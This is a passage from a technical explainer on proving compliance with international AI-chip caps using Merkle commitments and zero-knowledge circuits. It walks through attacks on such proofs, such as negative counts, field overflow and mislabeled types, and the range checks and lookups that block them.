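OpenWallet Foundation Labs calls for salts of at least 128 random bits, with a new one for every use. If the party reused its salts each quarter, an unchanged row would have the same hash, and the verifier could tell that the row had not changed. Perry and Zhukov calculate their salts from one secret key, which saves storage, but anyone who stole that key could guess the contents of every past declaration. Two million separate salts take up only about 34 MB, so the party has little reason to run that risk.

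#### Hiding the number of rows

The size of the tree can reveal roughly how large the fleet is. If the party builds the smallest tree that fits its record, a record with 210,000 rows has a path of 18 steps from each row to the root. A verifier that sees one path can then infer that the record has between 131,073 and 262,144 rows.

The remedy is to agree on a fixed number of slots and fill the unused ones with salted empty rows. The slowest chip in the example table is the H20, and a party that used its whole allowance on H20s would own about 1,067,000 chips, slightly more than 2<sup>20</sup>. The tree should therefore have 2<sup>21</sup> slots, or about 2.1 million, so that every path has 21 steps whatever the party owns. For the short layout, 64 slots would probably be enough.

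Cryptocurrency exchanges have the same problem when they prove how much they owe without revealing how many customers they have. *Distributed Auditing Proofs of Liabilities* (Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues, 2020) suggests a tree with 40 levels, which has room for about a trillion customers. If nearly all the slots hold the same default value, the work of computing the tree's hashes depends mainly on the number of filled slots, as *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs* (2018) explains. But anyone can recognize the hash of a branch full of defaults, so Chalkias and colleagues put a random-looking value in place of each empty branch.

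Copying that design carelessly would let a party cheat on a chip limit by hiding a branch of real rows behind a value that looks like padding, leaving them out of the sum. If an inspector later found one of those chips, the party could open that chip's row and claim it had been on the list all along. Chalkias and colleagues prevent this by attaching a committed subtotal to every node, so the total includes everything under a branch. With only 2.1 million slots, the circuit can instead read every slot and count the empty ones as zero.

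#### Which hash function to use

Rival countries may suspect each other's hash functions of containing deliberate weaknesses. Perry and Zhukov therefore hash everything with both the American SHA-256 and a Russian standard, and concatenate the results. The United States and China could pair SHA-256 with China's SM3. Anyone trying to change a row undetected would then have to break both functions.

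Placing the results side by side does not protect secrecy in the same way, because a weakness in either function could expose the row. Philippe and colleagues point to more complex combinations that preserve each security property as long as one of the functions has it. They also recommend committing again with new functions if people begin to doubt the old ones.

### The escrow for nuclear declarations

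The closest arms-control model for this procedure is the escrow that Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed for North Korea, in which the state commits first and opens entries later. Each point on their grid of the country has an 18-digit binary address that gives the path through the tree to that point's leaf. They expect only 100 to 200 of the points to be real sites.

A leaf for a real site opens in two stages. The outer message contains the site's coordinates, facility type and status, and a hash of an inner message that lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium. North Korea could reveal that a storage site exists but not reveal its contents until just before an inspection. In a chip agreement, the outer message could give a data center's location, and the inner message could give the root of its list of chips.

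The outer message also includes a random number from the state, which serves as the salt, and one from the inspectors, which shows that the state made the commitment after receiving it and so did not reuse an old declaration. For repeated declarations, Philippe and colleagues have the state sign each new commitment together with a hash of the previous one, which ties each commitment to all the earlier ones. A party that declares its chips every quarter should use both the inspectors' number and the signed hash.

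The two sides may disagree about the order in which to open entries. North Korea might prefer to start with sites that its rivals already know, while the United States would gain much more confidence from choosing at random, because a cheat who picks the order can put the false entries last.

Other proposals apply escrows to numerical limits. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) proposes an escrow to help confirm upper limits on warheads. The United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, published the *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), which describes how a state could show that it is keeping to a limit on missiles in silos even without a treaty partner. The state commits to a declaration, a public source of random numbers determines which silos to check, and satellite images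 show that those silos are empty. Satellites can't see chips inside a data center, so a similar check on chips needs people inside the building.

### A chip listed twice

Listing a chip twice raises a party's total, so under a simple cap it is more likely to be a mistake than a trick, but it can help a party get around a limit on each site's share. Site A has 55.7% of the example party's total. If no site may have more than 55%, the party can list 7,000 of site B's A100s twice. This raises the total to 155,575, which is still below the cap, and lowers A's share to just under 55%. Double listing would also benefit a party if future caps were a percentage of what each party declared at the start.

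The circuit could compare every chip with every other, but 210,000 chips make about 22 billion pairs. If the party first sorts the serial numbers, the circuit only has to check that each one is larger than the one before:

$$s_{i+1} - s_i - 1 \ge 0$$

To detect duplicates in a sorted list of serial numbers, it is enough to subtract each number from the next, subtract 1, and range-check the result. For the serial numbers 4, 11, 11 and 27 in a field of 97 elements, the results are 6, −1 and 15. The −1 wraps around to 96, which doesn't fit into five bits, so the check fails. With 210,000 chips, the circuit needs 209,999 of these comparisons.

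If the tree were sorted by serial number, the position of an opened row would reveal how many of the party's chips have lower serial numbers. The party should therefore shuffle the tree and give the circuit a sorted copy as part of the witness. To check that the copy has the same serial numbers, the circuit subtracts each serial number from a random number *z* and multiplies the results for each list. Order doesn't affect the product, so lists with the same serial numbers always give the same product, and with a 77-digit prime, different lists almost never do. In practice, the circuit would compare whole rows this way.

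The serial number could also serve as the row's address in the tree, like the coordinates in the North Korean scheme, so that each number has exactly one slot. *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) proves that anyone who could show two different entries at the same address, under the same root, would have found two inputs with the same hash. This rules out duplicate entries in practice only if such inputs are hard to find. They are not hard to find for the function that the paper's implementation uses to combine nodes, so the implementation has to assume that entries are unique.

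None of these methods works with the short layout alone, because it has no serial numbers.

### The same chip in two records

Two owners may list the same chip after a sale, or because both sides of a lease count it. A matching serial number on two lists could also mean that someone has copied it onto a second chip. The owners don't want to publish their serial numbers, and publishing hashes of them would reveal almost as much. If the serial numbers have 13 digits, there are ten trillion possible numbers, and one fast graphics card can hash them all in about ten minutes.

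A standard technique called private set intersection solves this. Each owner turns its serial numbers into field elements and raises them to a secret power. The owners then exchange results, and each raises the other's values to its own secret power. Suppose both list a chip whose number becomes 10 in the field of 97 elements, and their secret powers are 5 and 7. The first owner sends 10<sup>5</sup>, which wraps to 90, and the second raises that to the seventh power and gets 84. The second sends 10<sup>7</sup>, which wraps to 76, and the first raises that to the fifth power and also gets 84. The order of the two powers doesn't matter, so the same serial number always produces the same final value for both owners.

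With a large enough field, neither owner can find the other's serial numbers by trial, because it doesn't know the other's secret power. If each also shuffles the values before returning them, the owners learn only the lengths of the lists and the number of matches. They can add random values to hide the lengths. Each owner would have to prove that it used the serial numbers in its committed record. Both records would also need the same date, because otherwise a chip that changed hands between the two dates would look like a duplicate.

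### Showing that the type label is genuine

A false type label can hide far more computing power than a false count. If the example party labeled its 20,000 B200s as H20s, the number of chips would still be correct, but the recorded computing power of cluster A2 would fall from 45,500 H100-equivalents to 3,000, and the total from 153,370 to 110,870.

The manufacturer can prevent a party from mislabeling its chips by using digital signatures, which only the manufacturer can produce but anyone can check. At the factory, it signs each chip's serial number together with its part number. The party puts the signatures in the witness, and the circuit checks them against a public list of manufacturers' keys. The verifier learns that every part number is the one the manufacturer assigned, but sees neither the part numbers nor the serial numbers.

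For chips already in use, manufacturers would have to sign their old sales records. They could also commit to a list of every chip they have sold, and the party could prove that all its rows match entries on the list. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a registry of this kind, to which producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer of an advanced chip. The registry in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) tracks chips from the factory onward and includes serial numbers, past owners and declared uses.

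These labels are only as reliable as the manufacturer. A Chinese verifier would put little trust in a signature from Nvidia, as would an American verifier in one from Huawei. If the example party were Chinese, an American verifier could rely on the signatures for 84% of its chips, which is all of them except the Ascends. For the Ascends, it would want inspectors at the factory or samples to test.

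A signature also covers only a serial number, so the party could scrap an H20 and move its number to a B200. Nvidia builds a secret key into each H100, so an inspector can send the chip a random number and check the signed reply. The test fails if someone has extracted the key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the same warning about chips that report their own location, since a party with a stolen key could fake the location.

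### Chips left out of the record

A party can leave a chip off the list and still pass every check in the circuit. The commitment fixes the list, the sorting excludes duplicates, and the signatures confirm the chip types, but none of these shows that the list is complete.

This weakness is common in AI regulation. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have relied on developers' own figures for computing power, with no independent technical check. Perry and Zhukov's system also depends on honest national databases. They argue that the United States and Russia keep theirs accurate because an error could mean a lost warhead, and because foreign intelligence might expose falsified records. Part of that argument applies to companies, which need accurate lists of their chips for accounting and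 repairs. But a few hundred missing chips might be a clerical problem rather than an emergency like a missing warhead.

The best remedy is to count chips before their owners get them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make chips with features of 14 nanometers or smaller, the kind used for efficient AI training. It proposes that an international group monitor these factories, track the chips to their final owners, and hold the last known holder responsible for any that disappear. A party could then prove that its record includes every chip the resulting registry assigns to it. This would make omissions much harder, but whoever runs the registry would know most of what the party wanted to hide. Chips made before monitoring began could also still be missing.

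Experience with chemicals suggests that such registries would contain discrepancies. The body that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention compares the figures that exporting and importing countries declare for their trade in certain dual-use chemicals. The Stimson Center's *MATCH 2.0* (2025) reports discrepancies in 75% of the 2023 transfers above the reporting threshold. Serial numbers should make chips easier to match than bulk chemicals, but if even a few percent of chip sales failed to match, a party could pass off a hidden stock as bookkeeping errors.

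The commitment helps expose omissions once someone finds a hidden chip, because the party can't add a row to a root it has already published. If the party can't open a row for that chip's serial number in the latest root, and no later purchase explains the missing row, the verifier has good evidence that the party left the chip out.

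## Proving the weighted total

To show that it obeys the total cap, the example party must prove that the rows behind its published root add up to at most 160,000 H100-equivalents when weighted by the ratings in the public table. The proof's public inputs are the root, the table's hash and the cap. Everything else is part of the witness, including the type and number of chips in each row.

The circuit described here is a design built from standard parts, but cryptocurrency exchanges already use similar circuits to prove solvency. A proof of solvency shows, without revealing anyone's balance, that an exchange owns enough to repay the customers whose coins it holds. OtterSec's *PoRv2*, an open-source system for such proofs, multiplies each customer's hidden balances by public prices, much as the chip circuit multiplies hidden chip counts by public ratings. *PoRv2* then checks that the result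 is positive.

### The constraints in order

The circuit uses the short layout of the record, with one row for each chip type in each cluster and 64 slots in all. Slot *i* has a type *t<sub>i</sub>* and a count *n<sub>i</sub>*. Its rating *r<sub>i</sub>* is not in the record, so the circuit has to fetch it. *C* is the cap.

| Step | Constraint, for slots *i* = 1 to 64 |
|---|---|
| Open the rows | The hashes of all 64 rows combine into the published root |
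| Fetch the rating | (*t<sub>i</sub>*, *r<sub>i</sub>*) is an entry in the ratings table |
| Bound the count | 0 ≤ *n<sub>i</sub>* < 2<sup>21</sup> |
| Multiply | *w<sub>i</sub>* = *r<sub>i</sub>* × *n<sub>i</sub>* |
| Add | *A<sub>i</sub>* = *A*<sub>*i*−1</sub> + *w<sub>i</sub>*, starting from *A*<sub>0</sub> = 0 |
| Subtract from the cap | *D* = *C* − *A*<sub>64</sub> |
| Bound the difference | 0 ≤ *D* < 2<sup>28</sup> |

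The party opens the rows without revealing them by putting each row's contents and salt into the witness, and the circuit recomputes the hashes. The circuit reads all 64 slots, so the party cannot leave a committed row out of the sum. The adding step works like one in Summa, an open-source project for exchanges, which keeps a running total of customers' balances and checks that each total equals the previous one plus the new balance.

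With ratings in thousandths of an H100-equivalent, the example party's rows give the following values.

| Chips | Count | Rating | Product | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 40,000 | 1,000 | 40,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| B200 | 20,000 | 2,275 | 45,500,000 | 85,500,000 |
| A100 | 60,000 | 315 | 18,900,000 | 104,400,000 |
| TPU v5p | 50,000 | 464 | 23,200,000 | 127,600,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 30,000 | 809 | 24,270,000 | 151,870,000 |
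| H20 | 10,000 | 150 | 1,500,000 | 153,370,000 |

The other 58 slots are empty and have a count of zero, so they add nothing to the total, whatever their type. A row for destroyed chips must also add nothing, so a full circuit would multiply each row by an additional factor of 0 or 1, depending on its status.

The difference *D* is 160,000,000 − 153,370,000 = 6,630,000. It takes 23 bits, so it passes the 28-bit range check. If the B200's rating were 4,000, the total would be 187,870,000 and the difference would be −27,870,000. In a field with a 77-digit prime *p*, this wraps around to *p* − 27,870,000, which also has 77 digits. No 28-bit number equals it, so the party can't complete the witness or produce a proof.

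The number of bits depends on the cap. With 27 bits, the largest difference that could pass is 134,217,727. A party with fewer than about 25,782 H100-equivalents would have a larger difference, so it couldn't prove it was under the cap, even though it would be well under. With 28 bits, the limit is 268,435,455, which covers every lawful difference.

### Fetching a rating with a selector

An ordinary program could get the B200's rating by reading row 5 of the table. A circuit can't do this directly, because its equations are the same whatever chip type the party fills in.

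The simplest solution is a one-hot selector, a list of hidden bits with a single 1 at the chip's position in the table. In the nine-row table, the B200 is type 5, so its selector is 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0. If *b<sub>j</sub>* is the bit at position *j* and *ρ<sub>j</sub>* is the rating there, the constraints for a row with type *t* and rating *r* are

$$b_j(b_j - 1) = 0, \qquad \sum_j b_j = 1, \qquad \sum_j j\, b_j = t, \qquad \sum_j \rho_j\, b_j = r$$

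Together, the equations for the bits and their sum ensure that exactly one bit is 1. The sum for *t* ensures that this bit's position matches the type in the committed row, and the sum for *r* picks out the rating at the same position. Since both sums use the same bits, the party can't combine the B200's type with the H20's rating.

Without the condition that the bits add up to 1, the party could greatly understate its total. For each B200, it could set the bits for type 1, the A100, and type 4, the H20. The positions add up to 5, which matches the B200, but the ratings add up to only 315 + 150 = 465. The 20,000 B200s would then count as 9,300 H100-equivalents instead of 45,500.

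*Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar method for Bitcoin exchanges to prove they are solvent without revealing which coins they own. The balance at every Bitcoin address is public, so the exchange can take a long list of addresses that includes its own and multiply each balance by a hidden bit, which is 1 if it owns the address and 0 if it doesn't. The sum of the products is the exchange's holdings. The exchange must also prove that it has the secret key for every address with a 1.

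### Fetching a rating with a lookup argument

In each row, a selector needs one bit for every type in the table. A lookup argument avoids this repetition by proving for all the rows together that their values appear in the table.

The circuit must look up each row's type and rating as a pair. If it checked each against a separate list, the party could give its B200s the H20's rating of 150. *SoK*, a survey of lookup arguments by Hafezi, Anthoine and colleagues, calls a lookup of pairs or longer tuples a vector lookup. *NanoZK* (2026) uses pairs of inputs and matching outputs to prove that a language model calculated its activation functions correctly. The pairing prevents the prover from attaching a genuine output to the wrong input.

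#### Turning a pair into one number

The circuit can combine each pair into a single number by multiplying the type by a random number *β* and adding the rating. In the toy table from the discussion of table versions, the A100 has a rating of 3 and the H100 a rating of 10. If the A100 is type 1, the H100 is type 2 and *β* is 5, the A100's pair becomes 5 × 1 + 3 = 8 and the H100's becomes 5 × 2 + 10 = 20. An H100 with the A100's rating becomes 5 × 2 + 3 = 13, which matches neither value.

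The party must commit to its rows before it learns *β*. If the multiplier were instead fixed at 100,000, the B200's entry would be 5 × 100,000 + 2,275 = 502,275. Type 6 with a rating of −97,725 would give the same number, since 600,000 − 97,725 = 502,275. The party could then list chips of type 6 with this false rating, and each would lower its total by almost 98 H100-equivalents. A range check on the rating would also prevent this.

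#### Checking the whole record at once

The method known as logUp, which Haböck (2023), in *Multivariate lookups based on logarithmic derivatives*, describes, compares two sums of fractions. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is the combined number for row *i*, *v<sub>j</sub>* is the combined number for table entry *j*, and *m<sub>j</sub>* is the number of rows that use this entry, then

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{X - a_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{X - v_j}$$

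If every row matches an entry, both sides contain the same fractions. If a row has a false pair, the left side contains a fraction with no counterpart on the right, so the two sides agree at very few values of *X*. The circuit tests the equation at one random value.

Suppose a toy record has three rows, the first for H100s, the second for A100s and the third for more H100s. Their combined numbers are 20, 8 and 20, so the A100 entry is used once and the H100 entry twice. If *X* is 22, the denominators are 2 for H100s and 14 for A100s. In the field of 97 elements, 1/2 is 49 (since 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps to 1) and 1/14 is 7. The left side is 49 + 7 + 49 = 105, which wraps to 8, and the right side is 1 × 7 + 2 × 49 = 105, which also wraps to 8.

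If the party gives the first H100 row the A100's rating, that row's combined number is 13 and its fraction is 1/9, which is 54 in this field. The left side becomes 54 + 7 + 49 = 110, which wraps to 13, so it no longer equals 8. The party can't change the numbers of uses to fit, because it has to commit to them before it learns *X*. The party must also hide these numbers from the verifier, who could otherwise learn how many rows contain each chip type.

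The test can fail if the record has too many rows for the field. In the field of 97 elements, 97 copies of a false row would add up to 97 × 54, which wraps to 0, and the equation would hold as if they weren't there. Haböck's proof therefore requires a prime larger than the number of rows. *Sable* (2026), a system for proving the output of language models, makes about 7 × 10<sup>11</sup> lookups in one of its proofs, more than 300 times its prime, so it divides them into groups of at most 2<sup>30</sup>. A chip record with 2.1 million rows would be safe even with *Sable*'s prime.

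#### Other lookup methods

The older plookup method merges the rows and the table into one sorted list. In a valid list, any two neighbors are either equal or next to each other in the table, so a false value can be detected. By Haböck's count of operations, logUp is more than 3.9 times as fast when 20 columns use the same table, but the two are about equal for a single column. The chip circuit needs only one column of ratings, so either method would work. *Logup* (Soukhanov, 2025) presents a version for small tables that also prevents 97 false rows from adding up to zero.

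Other methods are meant for much larger tables. According to *Atlas* (2026), a method called cq processes the table in advance, so the work for each later proof depends only on the number of lookups. Lasso can handle tables too big to write out, such as every number from 0 to 2<sup>128</sup> − 1, if they have a regular structure. Ratings have no such structure, but a table of 1,000 chip types is small enough to need neither method. Lasso would be more useful for the range checks.

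### The cost with 10 and 1,000 chip types

For each row, a selector needs about two multiplications per type, one to check the bit and one to multiply it by the rating. LogUp needs about two per row, one to combine the pair and one to check its fraction, plus one for each entry in the table. The estimates below compare the two methods for the short layout with 64 slots and the long layout with 2<sup>21</sup>.

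| Slots | Chip types | Selector | LogUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10 | 1,280 | 138 |
| 64 | 1,000 | 128,000 | 1,128 |
| 2,097,152 | 10 | 42 million | 4.2 million |
| 2,097,152 | 1,000 | 4.2 billion | 4.2 million |

In the short layout with 10 types, the difference hardly matters, because rebuilding the tree takes 127 hashes, each needing a few hundred multiplications with a hash function designed for circuits, or tens of thousands with SHA-256. A selector is probably the better choice here because an inspector can understand it from four short equations.

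For the long layout, a lookup argument is clearly better. It is also attractive for a table with 512 rows, most of them reserved for future chips, because a selector has to include the reserved rows too. Designers don't have to write the lookup themselves, because the circuit-building library gnark includes *logderivlookup* (2023), which stores a table as pairs of positions and values and checks each pair with the same kind of sum. The type codes can be the positions and the ratings the values.

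### Whole numbers and rounding

Rounding each rating to the nearest thousandth of an H100 changes it by at most 0.0005, so for 210,000 chips the total can shift by at most 105 H100-equivalents. The actual shift is about 27, mostly because the A100's rating rounds from 0.31547 to 0.315.

Using millionths would have little practical value. Once both sides have agreed to count an A100 as 315 thousandths, that is its rating under the agreement, and the circuit adds no error of its own. Millionths would reduce the maximum shift to about 0.1 H100-equivalents. The cap would become 160 billion, and the final range check would need 38 bits instead of 28, which would add a little work to the proof.

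The circuit should not round anything after that. If a record had one row per chip, and the circuit divided each row's product by 1,000 and dropped the remainder to get a whole number of H100-equivalents, it would count each of the party's 60,000 A100s as zero.

### Negative numbers of chips

A party could try to offset real chips by entering a negative count. Suppose the example party buys 10,000 more H100s, which raises its total to 163,370, and then enters −10,000 H100s in an empty slot. In the field, −10,000 is the ordinary element *p* − 10,000. Multiplying it by the rating of 1,000 gives −10,000,000, which brings the sum back to 153,370,000.

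The range check on the final difference doesn't catch this, because the difference is again 6,630,000. The party fails only if the circuit also checks that each count fits into 21 bits, which *p* − 10,000 doesn't. Every slot needs this check, including those that are supposed to be empty. The 21-bit limit allows up to 2,097,151 chips per row, almost twice the largest lawful stock of H20s. In the long layout, each slot holds one chip or none, so the circuit only has to check that each count is 0 or 1.

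An exchange has a similar motive to cheat, because it looks more solvent if it appears to owe less. Provisions lets the exchange invent customers, because adding a balance of zero or more never lowers the total it appears to owe. A negative balance would lower that total, so the exchange must prove that every balance is between 0 and 2<sup>51</sup>. The upper limit is large enough to cover all the bitcoin that can ever exist, counted in its smallest unit.

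Checking only the combined value of several items can miss a false total for one of them. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance lets customers borrow one coin against another, so a customer can have a negative balance in one coin as long as the account's overall value is positive. ForkLog's *Expert Identifies Vulnerability in Binance's Reserve Audit Mechanism* reports researcher Enrico Bottazzi's warning that an exchange could invent a customer with a positive balance in a rarely traded coin and a negative balance in a popular one, and so appear to owe less of the popular coin.

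The same trick could work on an agreement with separate caps for training and inference. Suppose the circuit checked only that each cluster's training sum was not negative. The party could invent a cluster with 25,000 H100s and −10,000 GB300s. If the GB300 were rated 2.5 for training and 25 for inference, the cluster's training sum would be zero, so the cluster would pass the check. Its inference sum would be −225,000, which would hide an equal amount of real inference capacity.

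Each cap also needs its own sum. The *Summa Report* describes a fault in the project's third version, which used one check for the sum of all currencies. An exchange could understate what it owed in one currency and overstate what it owed in another by the same number. Likewise, a circuit that checked only the combined training and inference totals would let a party exceed one cap and offset the excess under the other.

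### Sums that are too large for the field

Even if every count is positive, a large enough sum can wrap around and look small. With 64 rows, counts below 2<sup>21</sup> and ratings of at most 10,000, the sum stays below about 1.3 × 10<sup>12</sup>, which is far too small to wrap around in a field with a 77-digit prime. Dagher and colleagues make the same calculation for Provisions and find that an overflow would take at least 2<sup>205</sup> accounts.

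Some newer proof systems use much smaller primes because computers can process them faster. A common choice is 2,013,265,921. The count's range check allows up to 2,097,151 H100s in a row. A row with that many has a product of 2,097,151,000, which wraps around to 83,885,079 with this prime. A party with about 2 million H100s could therefore "prove" that it had only 83,885. A 64-bit prime would be large enough to prevent this.

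Zellic's *Lack of wraparound protection in circuits* describes a critical fault in Singularity, a cryptocurrency system in which users exchange digital notes for new ones of the same total value. The circuit compared the totals in the field but had no overflow check to limit the individual amounts. In the field of 97 elements, a user could exchange two notes worth nothing for notes worth 40 and 57, because their sum, 97, wraps to 0. With the real prime, an attacker could have created notes of any value and emptied the system's vaults.

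### A public price that Binance's circuit didn't check

The most relevant fault for a chip circuit was in Binance's proof of solvency, which also multiplied hidden quantities by public weights. Within four days of the system's release on February 10, 2023, Ciattaglia, Barwikowski and colleagues (2023) reported in *Binance zk-SNARKs Proof of Solvency* that an exchange could invent debts owed by its customers and so reduce the assets it appeared to need.

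The circuit was supposed to reject any customer whose debts exceeded their assets, using a public price for each coin. It handled customers in batches of 864 and carried the totals for each coin from one batch to the next. To save work, it packed the customers' total assets, their total debt and the price into one number before hashing them:

$$\text{assets} \times 2^{128} + \text{debt} \times 2^{64} + \text{price}$$

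The circuit checked that the assets and the debt were below 2<sup>64</sup> but didn't check the price. A debt of 2 and a price of 3 therefore gave the same packed number as a debt of 1 and a price of 2<sup>64</sup> + 3. An exchange could have raised a coin's price enormously for one batch of invented customers, so that a single coin covered almost any debt. It could then have restored the normal price in the next batch, so the published price would have looked normal.

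The same packing caused a second fault. If the total debt reached 2<sup>64</sup>, it overflowed into the assets. Ciattaglia and colleagues considered this less serious because an exchange would gain nothing from it. Binance fixed both faults by adding range checks.

A circuit for a long chip record might also process it in batches, carrying a running total and the ratings from one batch to the next. Each batch should check its ratings against the table's hash and range-check every number before packing it with others. Making the ratings public does not replace these checks, since Binance's prices were public too.

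Ciattaglia and colleagues warned that nobody could confirm that proofs made before the fix were valid. In a treaty, discovering a similar flaw would cast doubt on every earlier declaration. The parties should keep their old records and salts so that they can prove the same roots again with a corrected circuit.

### Subtotals inside a Merkle tree

Some proofs of solvency do the addition in the Merkle tree itself. The Bitcoin developer Gregory Maxwell proposed a scheme in which each leaf contains a customer's balance and each node above contains the sum of the two below it, so the root contains the exchange's total debt. Customers check the path from their own balance to the root. *Breaking the binding* (Hu, Zhang and Guo, 2019) analyzes a flaw in the original version that lets an exchange understate this total.

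Suppose an exchange owes Alice 10 coins and Bob 5, but records a total of 10 instead of 15 in the node above them. The exchange tells Alice that her neighbor has 0 coins, and 10 + 0 is 10. It tells Bob that his neighbor has 5, and 5 + 5 is also 10. The node's hash covers only the total and the hashes of the two leaves, so it is the same for both claims. Alice and Bob can't recompute each other's hashes because they don't know each other's usernames.

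To fix this, Chalkias and colleagues (2020) recommend including both balances separately in the node's hash. The balances 10 and 0 then give a different hash from 5 and 5, so the exchange can't satisfy both customers. Another solution is to recompute the neighbor's hash inside a zero-knowledge circuit. *Security Analysis of Summa Proof of Solvency*, by qpzm, explains that this forces the exchange to use the balance behind the hash without revealing it to the other customer.

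The chip circuit is safe from this attack because it hashes every row and adds up the products itself. The attack would become possible if the parties replaced the circuit with a tree of subtotals and let inspectors at different sites check only their own paths, because the declaring party could make different claims to each inspector about the neighboring rows.

Software can be flawed even when its design is correct. *Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges* (Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji, 2022) reports that several well-known exchanges had deployed flawed proofs. Some used the outdated hash function SHA-1 or shortened their hashes to 8 bytes. Finding two inputs with the same 8-byte hash takes only about 4 billion attempts, which a fast graphics card can make in seconds.

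Other systems failed to give each customer a unique identifier. An exchange could then list a single row for two customers with the same balance and show it to both. A chip record without site and cluster fields would have the same weakness. If a party had two identical clusters, it could list only one and show that row to the inspectors at both.

### A shorter route with one commitment per chip type

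A party could avoid most of this circuit by publishing one commitment for each chip type in the table, including types that it doesn't own. Provisions uses Pedersen commitments, which have the form *g<sup>n</sup>h<sup>s</sup>*, where *n* is the hidden number, *s* is a random number, and *g* and *h* are public elements of a group in which exponents are hard to recover. Multiplying two of these commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their hidden numbers, and raising one to the power 2,275 multiplies its hidden number by 2,275. The verifier can raise each type's commitment to the power of its rating and multiply the results to get a commitment to the weighted total. Dividing *g*<sup>160,000,000</sup> by this gives a commitment to the unused allowance. The party then only has to provide range proofs for the allowance and for each count. This method is enough for a simple cap on the total,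 but it doesn't work if each row hides its type, because the verifier no longer knows which power to use. It also doesn't show that the counts match the rows that inspectors can open. An agreement that relies on spot checks would need a further proof that they match, which a circuit that reads the rows already provides.

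## Proving the limits for each site and for the largest cluster

The site cap requires a separate sum for each site, but the site labels are secret. A circuit can't use a secret label to choose which site's total to add a row to, for the same reason that it can't read a rating straight from the table. The usual solution is to sort the rows by site and keep a single running sum that restarts whenever the site changes.

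### Sorting the rows by site

The declaring party sorts the record on its own computers and puts the sorted copy in the witness. The circuit only checks the result. In the constraints below, row *i* of the sorted copy has site code *s<sub>i</sub>* and weighted amount *w<sub>i</sub>* (its rating times its count). The bit *e<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the row has the same site as the row above and 0 if not. The party also supplies a helper value, *q<sub>i</sub>*.

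| Step | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Same rows | The sorted copy is a rearrangement of the committed rows |
| Order | 0 ≤ *s<sub>i</sub>* − *s*<sub>*i*−1</sub> < 2<sup>7</sup> |
| Same site or new site | *e<sub>i</sub>*(*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s*<sub>*i*−1</sub>) = 0 and *e<sub>i</sub>* + *q<sub>i</sub>*(*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s*<sub>*i*−1</sub>) = 1 |
| Running sum | *S<sub>i</sub>* = *e<sub>i</sub>S*<sub>*i*−1</sub> + *w<sub>i</sub>* |
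| Site cap | 0 ≤ 90,000 − *S<sub>i</sub>* |

The rearrangement check, also used earlier for serial numbers, compares two products that don't depend on order. The two equations for *e<sub>i</sub>* determine its value. If the sites are the same, their difference is 0 and the second equation becomes *e<sub>i</sub>* = 1. If they differ, the first equation forces *e<sub>i</sub>* to be 0, and the party satisfies the second by setting *q<sub>i</sub>* to 1 divided by the difference. *PoneglyphDB* (Gu, Fang and Nawab, 2024), a system that answers queries about a private database and proves the answers correct, uses equivalent equations to find where each group of rows begins and ends.

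For the example party, with the site codes 1 to 4 standing for A to D, the sorted rows give these values in H100-equivalents.

| Site | Chips | Amount | Same site as above | Running sum | Room under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | H100 | 40,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| A | B200 | 45,500 | 1 | 85,500 | 4,500 |
| B | A100 | 18,900 | 0 | 18,900 | 71,100 |
| C | TPU v5p | 23,200 | 0 | 23,200 | 66,800 |
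| D | Ascend 910C | 24,270 | 0 | 24,270 | 65,730 |
| D | H20 | 1,500 | 1 | 25,770 | 64,230 |

The circuit can compare the running sum in every row with the cap, even though only the last sum for each site is the site's total. No amount is negative, so the running sum never decreases within a site, and if the last sum is under the cap, the earlier ones are too.

Suppose the B200's rating rose to 4, so that site A held 120,000 H100-equivalents. The party could try to hide the excess by placing site B's row between A's two rows. The sum would then restart twice and reach only 40,000, 18,900 and 80,000, all under the cap. The order check prevents this because going from site 2 (B) back to site 1 (A) gives a difference of −1, which fails the range check.

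The party could also try to swap the site labels of the B200s and the TPUs, which would leave 63,200 at A and 80,000 at C. This would work if the circuit checked each column of the table separately, since each column would still contain the same values. The rearrangement check therefore has to compare whole rows. To do this, the circuit first uses random multipliers to combine each row into a single number.

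### Adding up by site without sorting

A version of the logUp method can replace the sorting. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VerfGraph*, use it to prove how often each value appears in a hidden list. Replacing each appearance with a weighted amount turns the counts into sums. If *S<sub>s</sub>* is the hidden sum for site *s* and the agreement reserves 64 site codes, the test is

$$\sum_i \frac{w_i}{X - s_i} = \sum_{s=1}^{64} \frac{S_s}{X - s}$$

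Suppose a toy record has amounts of 4 and 5 at site 1 and 3 at site 2, so the true sums are 9 and 3. If *X* is 3, the denominators are 2 for site 1 and 1 for site 2, and 1/2 is 49 in the field of 97 elements. The left side is 4 × 49 + 5 × 49 + 3 = 444, which wraps to 56. The right side is 9 × 49 + 3, which is also 444. If the party claims sums of 6 and 6, the right side is 6 × 49 + 6 = 300, which wraps to 9, and the test fails. As with the ratings, the party has to commit to the rows and the sums before it learns *X*.

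This version needs one range check per site code, 64 in all, while the sorted version needs two per row. For a record with 2.1 million rows, that saves more than 4 million range checks. For the short layout, which has 64 rows, the saving hardly matters, and the sorted version is easier for an inspector to follow.

### One public commitment per site

In a simpler design, the party splits the record into one list per site and publishes a root for each list. Each site then has its own small proof, which uses the total-cap circuit with a cap of 90,000. This requires no sorting, and a visit to site A doesn't involve the lists for the other three sites.

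As with one proof per site, the roots reveal the number of sites unless the party pads the list to a fixed length. Even 64 roots of 32 bytes each take only about 2 KB.

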